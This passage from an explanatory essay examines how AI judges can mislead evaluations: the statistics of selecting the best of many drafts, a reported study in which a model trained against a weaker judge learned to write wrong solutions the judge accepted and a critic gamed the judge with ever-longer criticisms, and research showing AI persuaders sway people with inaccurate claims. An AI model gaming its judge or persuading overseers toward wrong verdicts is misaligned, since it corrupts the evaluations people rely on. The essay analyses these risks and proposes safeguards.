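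A simple model shows how much. Let a draft's score be

*score* = *quality* + *bias*

where quality and bias are independent, follow a normal distribution and have a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 drafts scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 units above average. Quality and bias contribute equally to the variation, so each accounts for half of that lead. The chosen draft is better than average by about 1.8 units, half as much as its score suggests.

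An AI system that writes no better than the experts could win almost every comparison by submitting only its best-scoring draft. If the expert writes one essay and the AI system writes 100 drafts, each of the 101 essays is equally likely to score highest, so the AI system wins 100 times in 101, or 99% of the time. Its essay would actually be better about 92% of the time, so the judge would usually be right. But the advantage would come from having 100 attempts, and a report that did not mention them would mislead readers about how well the system writes.

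Selection does more harm when a few drafts contain something that the judge greatly overrates. If one draft in 50 has a trick that earns 10 extra points from the judge, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 drafts has it, and such a draft will almost certainly win. The average gain in quality then falls from 1.8 units to about 0.6. Real scores also may not follow a normal distribution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that its trusted "gold" scores deviated from a normal distribution, particularly at the extremes, where selection operates.

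With any other strength of bias, the expected gain in quality is 2.51 times the correlation between score and quality. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained models to give writers feedback, using learned scores for whether the feedback identified the main problem, was specific to the story and would improve it. The combined score had a correlation of only 0.43 with people's ratings of how constructive the feedback was, though a panel of three AI judges did slightly worse, at 0.38. If people's ratings were a perfect measure of quality, a correlation of 0.43 would give a gain of about 1.1 units from 100 drafts. People preferred the trained models' feedback, so even a fairly weak judge can help improve a system, but the evidence of improvement comes from the human ratings rather than the score used in training.

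Training against a judge selects more strongly than choosing among 100 drafts does, and it can eventually make the work worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. The trained model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

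Adding a critic, trained to convince the judge that solutions were wrong, raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words.

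Kenton and colleagues could see the decline because they had the correct answers, though they did not use them to train the model with the critic. A developer who trained a model to write essays would see only the rising reward. If the developer then used the same judge to report a 95% win rate against human essayists, the figure would partly measure how well the model had learned that judge's preferences. Experts would have to check essays written after training, because a human-checked sample from before training would not cover the faults the model has since learned to exploit.

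### Persuasive AI and human confirmation

Human confirmation is weaker evidence if an AI system can talk people into a wrong verdict. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasive skill in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

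The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid for an average of eight hours' preparation. The AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as canvassers from a firm that had raised money for it before.

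Much of the AI systems' advantage came from how much they could write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People's suspicion that a partner was making things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of false claims.

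An expert's agreement after reading an AI judge's reasons is evidence that the verdict is right only if the expert is less likely to agree with a wrong verdict than with a correct one. If experts accept 90% of correct verdicts and 30% of wrong ones, their agreement triples the odds that a verdict is right, so a verdict with a 50% chance of being right now has a 75% chance. If a more persuasive judge gets them to accept 75% of its wrong verdicts, and they still accept 90% of correct ones, their agreement raises the chance from 50% to only about 55%.

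Nobody knows how close real experts are to the second case. The experiments used online participants discussing public policy, and the AI's advantage was smaller among those who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less). Specialists judging work in their own field may well be harder to persuade. Persuasion is also less of a concern when experts read two essays blind, with no explanation from the judge. It is still a concern because essays are partly meant to persuade, and one with many claims may seem better argued than it is.

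Experimenters can limit the effect by capping the length of the judge's explanation, which reduced the influence of both the persuaders and Kenton and colleagues' critic. Opposing reasons and a delay, as suggested earlier, should also help. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An expert who rereads both essays after such a delay, without the explanation, will probably judge mainly the essays.

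Researchers can also measure how often experts accept a wrong verdict, even without an answer key. An editor could damage good essays in ways that experts agree make them worse, such as removing a step that the argument needs. The AI judge would then argue for the damaged versions to other experts, who would not know about the edits. If they accepted 40% of those arguments, their agreement with one of the judge's ordinary verdicts could multiply the odds that the verdict is right by at most 2.5. The limit would be lower if the judge argues better for essays that it actually rates higher.
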